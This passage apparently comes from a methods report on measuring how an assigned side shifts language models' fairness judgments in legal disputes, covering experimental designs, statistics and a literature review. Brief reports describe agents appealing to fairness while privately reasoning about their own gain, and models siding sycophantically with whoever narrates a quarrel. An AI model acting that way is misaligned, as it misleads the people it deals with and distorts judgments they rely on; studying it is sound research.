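After the model gives its estimate, the experimenter can reveal its role and ask for a new figure in the same context, but a small change would be hard to interpret. Ni found that models tend to keep answers already in the context. When a one-line note named a wrong option on a multiple-choice question, 27.6 percent of initially correct answers ended up wrong, compared with 1.9 percent when the model's earlier reasoning and answer were also in the context. A note naming the right option corrected 80 percent of wrong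 answers without that earlier text and 23 percent with it.

Ni got almost the same results whether the earlier answer was presented as the model's own or as another participant's. A neutral figure of $30,000 in the context might therefore lower a plaintiff's next estimate, no matter who wrote the figure. Role-after-reading needs a fresh context in which no one has named a figure.

### The role moves closer to the question

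The subtraction that gives r assumes that j, the judging effect, is the same in both orders. But moving the role to the end of the file moves it from about 15,000 tokens before the question to immediately before it. If an instruction affects the answer more when it is closer to the question, j will be larger when the role comes after the reading.

Let n be the amount that the judging effect gains when the role is next to the question. The gaps are then

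role-first = r + j

role-after-reading = j + n

and the difference between them is r − n. If reading in a role adds $3,000 to the gap and nearness adds $5,000, the role-first gap will be $2,000 smaller than the role-after-reading gap. This is the reverse of the human pattern, and someone who ignored n would conclude that models judge more fairly when they know their side from the start.

Several results suggest that n can be large:

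- In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, models filled in missing sentences more accurately when the instructions were closer to the gap.
- Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions in separate messages. In the Qwen 3 models, the later instruction won between 69 and 89 percent of the time.
- In Ni's experiment, a bare claim that a wrong option was correct led to errors in 10.9 percent of cases when it was in the system prompt and 21.7 percent when it came after the answer options.

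Adding a persuasive argument to Ni's claim reversed the pattern. The model erred in 67 percent of cases when the note came just before the question and in 40 percent when it came after the options. If roles work the same way, a bare "You represent Jones" would have the most effect near the question, while a long brief explaining why Jones deserves compensation would have the most effect before the file. This is speculative, since Ni tested one model's answers to exam questions, but it is another reason to assign sides without arguing for them.

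Other studies found that position had little effect. In *AMEL* (2026), five one-sided exchanges in a 50-exchange conversation biased later judgments about equally whether they came at the start, at the end or in between. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports no consistent relation between an instruction's place in a list and how often models followed it. An experimenter therefore has to measure n for each model rather than take a value from the literature.

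### The crossed design

The solution is to vary two things independently: whether the prompt states the role before the file, and whether it states the role just before the question. This gives four conditions, with the following side gaps:

| | No role before the question | Role just before the question |
|---|---|---|
| **No role before the file** | 0 | j + n |
| **Role before the file** | r + j | r + j + n |

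The top-left condition is the neutral baseline, the top right is role-after-reading, and the bottom left is role-first. The bottom right is new and states the role both before and after the reading. Subtracting the role-after-reading gap from the gap in this new condition gives r, because both conditions have the role next to the question. Subtracting the role-first gap instead gives n.

Only the difference within the right-hand column isolates the reading effect, r. In the left-hand column, the early role is the only one in the prompt, so the model also uses it when judging, and the difference is r + j. The standard analysis of a two-by-two experiment would estimate the effect of the early role by averaging the two differences, giving r + j/2, which overstates the reading effect.

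The new condition also repeats the role, which may strengthen its effect. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed an instruction 65 percent of the time when it was repeated and 26 percent when it appeared only in a tool description. If repetition affects roles in the same way, the subtraction will overstate r. The experimenter can reduce this problem by stating the role twice after the file in the role-after-reading condition, so that both prompts contain it twice.

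Extra text can affect answers even when it is irrelevant. Ni found that adding a paragraph of everyday sentences to the misleading note reduced errors by 4 to 7 points. Where a condition has no role, the prompt should therefore contain a neutral sentence of similar length in its place, such as "This file concerns a dispute between two drivers."

### System prompts, message boundaries and long files

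Developers often put an agent's role in the system prompt. If an experimenter does this in the role-first condition but gives the late role in a user message, the message type changes along with the position. Ni varied the message type alone by moving the same note from the end of the system prompt to the start of the user's message, which kept its position relative to the question. The errors changed by only 3 to 6 points.

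The type of message mattered more in other studies. Laddha and colleagues tested choices of tools and files, and in every model an instruction at the start won 6 to 49 points less often as a system message than as a labelled user message. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), moving rules from the system prompt to the user's message improved compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and reduced it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. *Position is Power* (2025) found that demographic information had a larger effect on how models allocated resources when it was in the system prompt.

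The simplest solution is to put the role in a user message in all four conditions, and to test a role in the system prompt separately because many real agents have one. With some models, a role given later in the conversation has to go in a user message. Qwen 3.5's chat format, for example, rejects a system message that isn't first.

How the text is divided into messages also matters. When Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting instructions in the same message, models followed the first 72 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 23 to 63 percent when the instructions were in separate messages. The request for a neutral estimate conflicts to some degree with "You represent Jones", so putting them in the same message in one condition and in separate messages in another could change the gap. All four conditions should divide the text into messages in the same way.

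The length of the file may also affect n. In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026), position had a small effect in prompts of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, but it wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An exploratory test with longer prompts suggested that models might miss information buried in them. *LongReason* (2025) tested older models on texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed poorly when the question came before the text, while GPT-4o did about equally well in both orders, especially with shorter texts.

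A result from a two-page summary of the case therefore may not hold for the full 27 pages. An experimenter could test this by running the crossed design on the short file, then on the same file with uncontested exhibits added, such as insurance forms and road maps. If n grows with length while r stays the same, the added distance is changing the role's effect on judgment. An experimenter who compared only role-first with role-after-reading would mistake this for a change in how the model reads the facts.

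## Role-reversal designs and how to estimate the shift

The crossed design compares the estimates one model gives from each side of the same case. This is role reversal in the strict sense, but people also use the name for three other procedures, each suited to a different question.

| Design | What the experimenter exchanges | What the comparison identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts | The assigned side, in separate runs on an identical file | How far the side moves the estimate |
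| Mid-conversation switch | The assigned side, within one conversation | The effect of the side, mixed with whatever carries over from the earlier role |
| Seat exchange | The seats of two different models in a negotiation | The advantage of a seat, apart from the skill of a model |
| Mirrored case | Names, order of testimony and who is injured | Whether the gap depends on such details of the file |

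### The same case in fresh contexts

The 1993 litigation experiment compared 80 people in the plaintiff role with 80 others in the defendant role. Individual answers varied so much that the gap of $17,709 has a standard error of roughly $5,200. The data can't show what any one plaintiff would have said as a defendant.

A model can answer in both roles without remembering the first, so the experimenter can measure the gap between roles for one model on one case, with no differences between readers to average out. The roles are paired by model and case, but a given run for Jones is not matched with any particular run for Johnson.

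The two batches must also come from the same model, and an unchanged name doesn't guarantee that, because providers update their models without renaming them (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). Alternating between plaintiff and defendant runs prevents an update from affecting only one side.

Here is an invented example, with average fairness estimates for one case and a neutral baseline of $30,000:

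| Order | Plaintiff's side | Defendant's side | Side gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-first | $38,000 | $26,000 | $12,000 |
| Role-after-reading | $35,000 | $29,000 | $6,000 |

If a role affects judging equally wherever it appears in the prompt, then by the subtraction explained earlier, $6,000 of the role-first gap comes from judging and the other $6,000 from reading.

In the role-first condition, the plaintiff's side moved $8,000 up from neutral and the defendant's side moved $4,000 down. In the role-after-reading condition, they moved $5,000 up and $1,000 down. Reading in a role therefore added $3,000 to each side's shift. The plaintiff's side shifted $4,000 more than the defendant's side in both conditions.

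The five averages fit two explanations. The model may be a more partisan advocate for plaintiffs than for defendants. Alternatively, since the midpoint between the two sides is $32,000 in both orders, having any role at all might raise the estimate by $2,000, perhaps because the role prompts mention a lawsuit and the neutral prompt doesn't. The side would then move the estimate equally in both directions, by $6,000 in role-first and $3,000 in role-after-reading.

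### Changing sides in one conversation

An experimenter can save time by asking the model for its estimate as Jones's representative and then writing, "You now represent Johnson. What would be fair?" The model's context then contains its earlier role, its first figure and any argument it made for that figure. Their influence on the second answer is called carry-over.

Experiments with people show that carry-over is hard to predict. In *Fair Shares* (Konow, 2000), pairs of students stuffed letters into envelopes to earn money for a joint account. Each student prepared ten letters, but the experimenter arbitrarily credited one with 55 to 75 cents a letter and the other with 25 to 45 cents. The better-paid student then divided the money and kept 59 percent on average. Immediately afterwards, the same students divided the earnings of two strangers with the same unequal rates and gave 56 percent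 to the better-paid stranger. Students who had never had a stake gave the better-paid stranger 51 percent.

Konow's explanation is that people who take more than a fair share ease their discomfort by persuading themselves that the larger share is fair, and that they still believe this when they no longer have a stake in the division. One participant wrote, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason." Konow also discusses another possibility, that some people repeated their first division to look consistent.

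Halko and Miettinen (2017), in *From ideals to deals*, found no such effect. A "rich" stakeholder with 6 euros and a "poor" one with nothing had another 12 euros to divide, and arbitrators with no stake also proposed divisions. Participants changed roles between rounds. Arbitrators who had been the rich stakeholder gave the poor one 7.11 euros, and those who had been the poor stakeholder gave 6.75. The difference is not significant, and it is in the opposite direction from a bias toward the earlier role. Halko and Miettinen note that luck alone decided who was rich in their experiment, whereas Konow's students had worked for their money.

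Stakeholders who had just been arbitrators were less impartial than those who had not, though Halko and Miettinen had expected the opposite. When stakeholders without arbitration experience could impose a division, the poor took 7.43 euros and the rich left the poor 5.13, a gap of 2.30. Among those who had just been arbitrators, the figures were 8.26 and 5.24, a gap of 3.02. The evidence that arbitrating widens the gap is weaker than the p-value of 0.026 suggests, because Halko and Miettinen adopted the hypothesis after looking at their first 60 participants, who seem to be part of the final sample of about 200.

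Models may well stick to their earlier figure, as Ni's models stuck to multiple-choice answers already in the context. Suppose that, after switching roles, the model in the invented example moves a quarter of the way back towards its first answer. If it starts as plaintiff, it says $38,000 and then $29,000 instead of $26,000. If it starts as defendant, it says $26,000 and then $35,000 instead of $38,000. Either way, the gap is $9,000, compared with $12,000 when each role has a fresh context.

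Running the conversation in both orders and averaging the results, the usual remedy for order effects, would still give $9,000. Averaging removes any general tendency for second answers to be higher or lower, but this kind of carry-over shrinks the gap in both orders. A model that overcorrects after changing sides would inflate the gap in both orders.

The mid-conversation switch is useful for measuring carry-over. A developer whose agent handles both parties in one thread needs to know about the missing $3,000, and can calculate it by subtracting the gap within the conversation from the fresh-context gap.

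### Exchanging seats in a negotiation

Negotiation benchmarks mostly measure which model bargains better. A model can win because it is skilful or because it has the more advantageous role, so experimenters have the models swap roles.

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had older models trade two kinds of resources. GPT-4 won 76 percent of the games that had a winner when it moved second against Claude 2.1, and Claude 2.1 won 72 percent when it moved second. Averaged over the two orders, the second mover won 74 percent of the time and GPT-4 won 52 percent, so testing only one order would have made whichever model moved second look clearly better. With 60 games in each order, GPT-4's small lead could easily be chance.

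More recent models fill a complete two-by-two table. In Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a payment, and the outcome is the buyer's share of the surplus, the total profit that the two sides divide:

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Take the two cells where the models differ. The buyer gets 52.3 percent when the stronger model buys and 35.2 percent when the weaker one does. The average, 43.75 percent, is the share that goes with the buyer's seat. Half the difference, 8.55 points, is what the stronger model gains in either seat:

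GPT-5.2 buying = 43.75 + 8.55 = 52.3

GPT-5-mini buying = 43.75 − 8.55 = 35.2

This calculation assumes that the effects of seat and skill add, which is only approximately true. If they added exactly, the buyer would also get 43.75 percent when two copies of the same model negotiate. Instead, the buyer gets 37.9 percent when both sides are GPT-5.2 and 41.9 percent when both are GPT-5-mini.

The direction of the seat's advantage can also change with the pair of models. When Gemini 3 Pro bought from Qwen3-Max, it got 79.0 percent, and when they swapped seats, Qwen3-Max got 61.2 percent as buyer. Averaging the two shares gives 70.1 percent for the buyer's seat, compared with less than half between the GPT models in the same game. Between two copies of Qwen3-Max, the buyer took 91.4 percent. An experimenter therefore can't measure a seat's value once with one model and subtract it from another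 model's results.

Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, had every model play both sides and both starting positions, then averaged the outcomes. Averaging makes the ranking fair, but it discards the difference between the sides, which a study of self-serving judgment needs. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) runs a full tournament in which every model meets every other in both roles, which also makes it possible to see a model's effect on its opponents.

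*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the opponent with a simulator whose private price limit and bargaining rules the evaluator knows. All 13 agents tested faced the same 1,800 episodes, so a difference between agents can't come from a stronger or weaker opponent. But a simulated seller can be easier to deal with than a simulated buyer, so comparing the buyer and seller roles would require simulators that treat the two sides alike.

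### What payoffs leave out

Knowing exactly who got what would not show what either agent considered fair. Suppose one agent for Jones thinks $30,000 is fair and bargains hard, and another thinks $45,000 is fair but concedes quickly. Each may settle at $35,000.

Halko and Miettinen's data show that demands can differ greatly from preferences. In their bargaining game, both stakeholders named a demand at the same time, and if the two demands added up to more than the 12 euros available, everyone got nothing. Rich stakeholders in the first round demanded 5.40 euros but took 6.87 when they could impose the division, while poor stakeholders demanded 6.07 and took 7.43. The risk of an impasse held their demands down. Arbitration experience then lowered the rich stakeholders' demands to 4.72, but the amount they took when imposing the division hardly changed. Someone who saw only the demands would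 have concluded that their sense of fairness had shifted.

Payoffs between models respond just as readily to things that have nothing to do with fairness. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value a deal would lose for it with each round of delay. These stated levels of patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the buyer's share that the experimental factors explained. Outcomes were also closer to an even split than economic theory predicted. Impatient buyers got 40 percent of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13 percent, and patient buyers got 71 percent, compared with about 91. A preference for equality could produce this, but so could a habit of splitting the difference.

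Some researchers define fairness by the outcome. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, scores agents partly on envy-freeness, which holds when neither party would rather have the other's share. This is a reasonable way to evaluate a division, but two agents who each tried to take everything may still reach an envy-free result.

The agents' messages can't replace a private question either. Liang and Xu used a language model to compare what agents told their opponents with what they reasoned privately, and it flagged cases in which an agent appealed to fairness while privately reasoning about its own gain.

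### Mirroring the case

In the litigation file, the plaintiff is always Jones. If the file also always gives the plaintiff's testimony first, each side is tied to a name and a position in the text. A general bias toward the name Jones, or toward whichever witness speaks first, would raise both sides' estimates equally and so would not affect the gap between them. But the names and the order may also affect how strongly a model favours its client. For example, if a model favours its client more when it reads that client's account last, the defendant's shift would look larger than the plaintiff's for no legal reason.

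In a mirrored file, Johnson is the injured motorcyclist who sues, Jones is the driver, and the defendant's testimony comes first. The unchanged instruction "You represent Jones" now puts the model on the defendant's side. If the gap is the same in both versions, the names and the order of testimony probably didn't cause it. If it differs, the experimenter has to swap the names and the order separately to find out which one mattered.

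A more ambitious mirrored case also swaps the injury, so that the driver is hurt and sues the motorcyclist. Each person is then the plaintiff in one version and the defendant in the other, which helps to separate judgments about their conduct from the effect of the assigned side. Experimenters can't do this with the Jones file, because a car driver would rarely suffer the same injuries in such a crash. They would need a new case with two similar cars and equally good evidence against both drivers.

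The mirrored case supplements the fresh-context comparison but can't replace it. If the only data are one estimate for the plaintiff in the original file and one for the defendant in the mirrored file, the two estimates differ in both side and file.

### The estimating equation

With many cases, a regression can estimate all the effects at once. For the no-side, role-first and role-after-reading conditions, each run provides one fairness estimate Y:

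Y = a(c) + m·R + b·S + t·E + g·(S × E) + error

- a(c) is the neutral baseline for case c. These case effects absorb the fact that a broken wrist and a spinal injury are worth very different sums.
- R is 1 if the model has a side and 0 if it doesn't, so m is the effect of having any role.
- S is +½ for the plaintiff's side, −½ for the defendant's and 0 for neither, so b is the side gap in role-after-reading.
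- E is 1 if the role comes before the file and 0 otherwise, so t is the amount by which an early role raises or lowers both sides together.
- S × E is the interaction of side and timing, and g is the extra gap that an early role produces.

The invented figures give a = $30,000, m = $2,000, b = $6,000, t = 0 and g = $6,000. For the plaintiff's side in role-first, the equation gives 30,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 0 + 3,000 = $38,000, as in the table. The reading effect is g, the coefficient on the interaction. The crossed design adds a variable for a role placed next to the question, and that variable's interaction with the side.

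If S is coded 1 for the plaintiff and 0 for the defendant, as many analysts would do, the coefficient t describes only the defendants. In this example, assigning roles early lowers the defendant's fairness estimate by $3,000 and raises the plaintiff's by the same amount, so t is −$3,000. That coefficient could be misread as showing that early roles lower fairness estimates on both sides.

If gaps grow with the size of the claim, the regression can use the logarithm of the estimate, so that the coefficients approximate proportional changes. This fails when a model estimates that Jones should get nothing, because zero has no logarithm. Dividing each estimate by the case's neutral baseline is safer, as long as the baseline isn't close to zero.

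### Why a thousand samples are not a thousand observations

The equation gives every case the same gap, which is almost certainly wrong. A model may side strongly with its client in one dispute and hardly at all in another, and its gap may depend on how the question is worded. A thousand runs of one prompt cover only one case and one wording, so they can't show how much the gap varies across cases or wordings.

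Let A be the standard deviation of the gap between cases, B its standard deviation between wordings, and V the standard deviation of single answers to the same prompt. With C cases, W wordings that all the cases share, and K runs per side for each combination, the variance of the average gap is roughly

A²/C + B²/W + 2V²/(C × W × K)

Extra runs shrink only the last term. To continue the invented example, let A be $5,000, B be $3,000 and V be $8,000, and spend 1,000 runs per side in three ways:

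| Cases | Wordings | Runs per side for each combination | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | $5,800 |
| 50 | 1 | 20 | $3,100 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | $1,200 |

Treating every run as independent would give a standard error of about $360 in all three rows. The mistake could not be detected from the first row's data, because measuring how much cases differ takes more than one case.

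Several papers on model evaluation caution against treating related answers as independent. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question but counts each question as one independent unit, because answers to paraphrases resemble each other. According to a 2026 paper by Messing that Kaplan cites, typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40 to 60 percent too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposes clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity of answers within a group.

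A simple alternative is to resample the cases at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of each drawn case together, then recalculate the gap and repeat this several thousand times to see how much the gap varies. Kaplan does this with whole questions. If all the cases share the same few wordings, the wordings need resampling too, or the calculation omits the B²/W term. All these methods need a reasonable number of cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual confidence intervals can fail on small sets of questions, and considers a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

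Both sides should judge the same cases, because subtracting within a case removes the differences in what the cases are worth. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in the answers, reports that controlled comparisons of this kind can detect differences several times smaller than uncontrolled ones can. Using the same cases also helps with g, which is a difference between two gaps and would normally be harder to estimate than either one. If the same cases and wordings appear in both orders, much of their variation cancels.

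### How to support a finding of no shift

A gap that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was too small. To support "no shift", the experimenter has to show that any gap is too small to matter, which is the purpose of an equivalence test.

Before seeing the data, the experimenter chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be negligible in practice. The experimenter then tries to reject two claims: that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, and that it is at least as large in the opposite direction. Both can be rejected at the 5 percent level if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies within the margin on either side of zero.

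Suppose the margin is $1,500, which is 5 percent of the neutral baseline, and the measured gap is $400. With a standard error of $500, the interval runs from about −$420 to $1,220, which is within the margin, so the test supports equivalence. With the $1,200 standard error from the best row of the table, the interval runs from about −$1,570 to $2,370. That result is inconclusive because the interval includes zero but also extends beyond the margin.

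Showing that a gap is absent can therefore take a larger experiment than showing that it exists. If the true gap is zero, an experiment needs a standard error of about $510 to have an 80 percent chance of passing this test. With the invented figures, a claim about wordings in general would need about 200 cases and 80 wordings. For a claim about one fixed wording, the B²/W term drops out, and 200 cases with ten runs per side would be enough. The narrower claim is often more useful, since a deployed agent usually has one prompt.

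Choosing the margin takes judgment, and a wide margin makes the test easy to pass. The human gap of $17,709 would be a poor guide, because a model with half that gap could still pass. The test also measures only the average gap, so the experimenter should report the spread across cases as well. If a model's gap is $5,000 in half the cases and −$5,000 in the other half, the average is zero even though the side changes every answer.

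Two of Kaplan's checks apply to this problem. The first is a null test, which compares two batches from the same model under identical conditions. Here, an experimenter would run the plaintiff's prompt twice and treat the batches as opposing sides to see how large a gap noise alone produces. The second is a known dose, a deliberate change that the method ought to detect. The experimenter could instruct the model to shade its figure slightly in its client's favour. If the analysis misses that shift, its failure to find one elsewhere is only weak evidence that none exists.

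Kaplan's results also suggest that a finding of no shift should apply only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 percent. With reasoning off, the same trained models shifted steadily as the share grew. A side gap that is absent when a model reasons could likewise appear when an operator turns reasoning off to save money, so the equivalence test has to pass in both settings to support a claim of no shift in both.

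## How far current models' judgments move with their side

A direct test would give a model a case file, vary whether it learns its side before or after reading, and ask it from each side what settlement would be fair. No published study appears to have done this, and no one seems to have measured a model's side gap in dollars or separated a role's effect on reading from its effect on judging. Researchers have measured related things, such as how a lawyer's summary changes with the client and how often a model absolves the person who tells it about a quarrel, but these results can't be converted into a side gap.

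### Opposite clients in the same case

The Swiss study of legal summaries by Cho and colleagues is closest to the litigation experiment because its models represented both sides of the same civil disputes. In the 100 private-law cases, the two lawyers' instructions differed only in whether the client resembled the plaintiff or the defendant.

Two evaluator models scored these summaries on the same balance of favourable and unfavourable facts as in the criminal cases, counted here from the plaintiff's point of view. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the average score was 0.022 for the plaintiff's lawyer and 0.006 for the defendant's, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. With a DeepSeek model, the averages were −0.019 and −0.044, a gap of 2.5 points. The plaintiff's lawyer scored higher with both evaluators, which is the self-serving direction.

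This is weak evidence of a shift. Summaries written with no role scored 0.032 with one evaluator and −0.040 with the other, so changing the evaluator moved the neutral baseline by 7.2 points, about three times the larger gap. When the evaluators scored the court's legal reasoning instead of the facts, the gap was 0.6 points with GPT-4o and −2.4 points with DeepSeek.

One would also expect a small gap from these documents, because the models summarised finished rulings. Cho and colleagues note that a ruling records only facts that nobody disputes or that a party has proved. Rulings therefore leave out most of the kind of conflicting testimony that makes the Jones file ambiguous, and they reveal who won. A model might be much more partisan about an undecided case.

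Simulated trials give both sides an advocate, but most published ones don't measure how far a model's judgments move with its side. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) staged Chinese civil trials in which Kimi-K2.5 played the judge and Qwen3.5-27B played both parties. They rewrote the instructions to make the judge formalist, concerned with substance over form, highly empathetic or impatient. Kimi-K2.5 then scored each judgment by how closely it matched the real court's ruling. On 30 cases, the average score fell from 5.47 to between 4.57 and 4.91, depending on the instructions.

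There, the judge's role varied. Chen and colleagues also strengthened one party's instructions at a time, which is closer to the question of sides. A stronger plaintiff raised the score to 5.82, and a stronger defendant lowered it to 4.91. They attribute the asymmetry to the plaintiff's job in a civil trial, since a clear plaintiff sets out the claims and remedies the judge has to rule on.

That may be right, but the score doesn't show whether an award was too high or too low. If the real court awarded 30,000 yuan, awards of 20,000 and 40,000 could lose the same marks. The stronger plaintiff may have pushed awards up towards the real figure, or may only have made the judgments more complete. The average award in each condition would show which happened.

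*LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators with other purposes. One improves lawyer agents through repeated debates, one reproduces Chinese criminal procedure, and one looks for harmful strategies that the rules allow. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) scores mediations on success, satisfaction, consensus and the risk of litigation. Parties with a competitive style did worse and raised the risk of litigation. A satisfaction score may be related to a private fairness estimate, but a party can be satisfied with a settlement that it considers unfairly generous to itself.

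Bargaining results do not fill the gap either. Liang and Xu caution that their buyers and sellers had role-specific prompts, so the shares of surplus reflect behaviour under those prompts and are not estimates of an intrinsic bargaining bias.

### The party who tells the story

There is much more evidence about models siding with the person who asks. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the forum's readers had judged that the poster was not in the wrong. A second version told the same conflict from the other party's point of view. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other version the mother asks whether she was wrong to go.

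Klem and Peters asked each model to clear or blame the narrator of a conflict without giving reasons, and counted how often it cleared the narrators on both sides. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 82.3 percent of conflicts through its API (the interface developers use) and in 43.0 percent through its consumer app. The three American models, ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did so more often in their apps than through their APIs, by 24.2 percentage points for ChatGPT.

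This is a role reversal on the user's side, and some algebra shows how it relates to a shift. Call the parties A and B. A verdict favours A if the model clears A when A is the narrator, or blames B when B is. The narrator's effect on support for A is then

P(clears A) − P(blames B) = P(clears A) + P(clears B) − 1

which works out to

net shift = share of conflicts with both narrators cleared − share with both blamed

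Klem and Peters report how often DeepSeek cleared both narrators in a conflict, but not how often it blamed both. Its net shift towards the narrator is the first rate minus the second, so it can only be given as a range. Through the API, DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3 percent of conflicts, so it can have blamed both in at most 17.7 percent, and its net shift was between 64.6 and 82.3 points. In the app, the same calculation gives a range from −14 to 43 points, so there may have been no net shift.

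Even the large shift could have causes other than sycophancy. A model that tends not to blame anybody would clear both narrators, regardless of who they were. Each prompt also contained only one party's account, and someone who hears one side of a story can reasonably lean towards it. The study had no neutral baseline, such as a bystander's account of the same quarrel, to separate these possibilities from sycophancy.

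Christian and Mazor avoided both problems because their models read both accounts and had to pick a side. The shifts they found are therefore the best evidence that a side label alone can change a model's judgment. However, the label refers to the user's side, and the model does not represent anyone.

They also tested something close to the neutral third-party question in the litigation experiments by telling the models to ignore which party was the user, or to estimate what they would have answered without knowing. GPT-4.1 still favoured the user by between 2.5 and 6.6 logits under most of these instructions, and Qwen by more than 11. A 2.5-logit swing centred on even odds moves support for the same party from 78 percent to 22 percent. Asking for a neutral view may therefore reduce a side gap in a settlement case, but experimenters shouldn't count on it to remove the gap.

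*What Did They Mean?* (2026) presented ambiguous social situations either in the first person or in the third, as a bystander's account. Models adopted the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person responses and 7 of 36 third-person ones. They reversed it in 3 first-person responses and 6 third-person ones. Both differences suggest that models side with the person who asks, but with so few responses either could easily be due to chance. The first-person and third-person situations were also comparable but not identical.

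The order of the parties can produce effects of a similar size. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as legal judges and found that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the party it read first, and Claude Haiku the one it read second. If a test always puts the client's account first, some models will seem to favour the client and others the other party because of order alone. Christian and Mazor average over both orders, which largely removes the problem.

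### Credit, blame and a stake of one's own

Outside the litigation experiments, researchers often use "self-serving bias" to mean taking credit for success and blaming failure on something else. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for this by telling a model that it succeeded or failed at a task, then asking how far its own qualities explain the result. A model's score for self-serving bias may therefore come from a test that doesn't measure its judgments of fair settlements.

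Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, measured how agents assign credit and blame in a joint task. Two agents each choose one of nine places to look for food. Places further out offer more food and a higher risk of meeting a predator. The pair goes to the midpoint of the two choices and shares the result equally. Each agent then divides the credit for a harvest, or the blame for an attack, between itself and its partner. Its bias is the share of credit it claims minus the share of blame it accepts.

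Okada and colleagues gave this task to 800 Llama-3.3-70B agents and compared them with 764 people who had done it. The average bias was 0.031 for the agents and 0.081 for the people. If each group accepted half the blame, the agents would claim about 53 percent of the credit and the people about 58 percent.

Among people, the bias came mostly from the more cautious partner, who claimed 47 percent of the credit but accepted only 30 percent of the blame. Among agents, it came from the bold partner, who claimed 66 percent of the credit and accepted 57 percent of the blame, while the cautious partner took about 43 percent of each. The agents' bias, though smaller, may be harder to defend, because a cautious partner can reasonably refuse blame on the grounds that the other took the bigger risk, and a bold partner can't.

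Some of the difference in size may come from the answer scale, which had only five levels. Agents chose the midpoint in 74 percent of rounds. An agent that would have given itself 60 percent of the credit on a finer scale would have had to choose between 50 and 75 percent, and rounding down would have hidden its bias. Okada and colleagues tested one model. They also had no outside observer divide the responsibility, so the data can't show whether agents gave themselves too much credit or too little blame.

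Unlike credit and blame, which concern the past, a fairness estimate concerns who should get what. Hosseini and Khanna earlier found that models answered this question differently when they were among the recipients, but this doesn't amount to a self-serving shift because the same models sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes gave up value for others.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured candidates and technologies aligned with themselves, and that telling them to be "neutral and unbiased" usually didn't reduce this at all. The paper takes this as evidence against role-playing, since a model playing a part should change its behaviour when the part changes. The argument has some force, but those models were favouring their own identity, while a model told to represent Jones has only a client to favour. How well a neutrality instruction works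 against loyalty to a client is still an open question.

### Roles that change what a model believes

Researchers have compared models with people in assigned legal roles since at least 2023, when Wu, Peng and colleagues, in *Smart Agent-Based Modeling*, had GPT-4 play defendants who receive a plea offer. The defendant's car has hit a pedestrian, and the prosecution must prove speeding. The defendant has a 50 percent chance of being convicted and losing their driving licence for 60 months. The prosecutor offers a 30-month suspension, equal to the expected punishment at trial, in return for a guilty plea. Depending on the prompt, the defendant had been speeding, had not been speeding, or was unsure.

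| Defendant | Guilty | Innocent | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4 with a demographic persona | 98.5% | 19% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4 with a persona and three worked examples | 60% | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| People, in an earlier study | 44% | 23% | 23% |

The table shows how many defendants accepted the offer. Human defendants who were unsure of their guilt accepted as rarely as innocent ones, which the earlier researchers read as an egocentric bias. With GPT-4, unsure defendants accepted as often as guilty ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback gave the model unusually high ethical standards.

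A simpler explanation may be that the offer was fair in expected value and removed the risk of a worse outcome, so a model would accept it unless the prompt gave it a reason to refuse. Knowing that one is innocent is such a reason, but being unsure is not.

The results also depended heavily on the prompt. After two worked examples, only 35 percent of unsure defendants accepted. Wu and colleagues wrote the examples to make the agents resemble people, so the resemblance that followed is evidence of the examples' effect. The human participants were law students who had read about a different crime, so their results can be compared with GPT-4's only loosely, and only in the pattern across the three groups.

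*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) tested more directly whether models reason towards conclusions that suit them. It repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning on ten models from five families, and models without a persona did not reproduce the human pattern. This is consistent with models needing a role to give them a motive, but the questions were political, and the experiment did not assign the models a side in a dispute.

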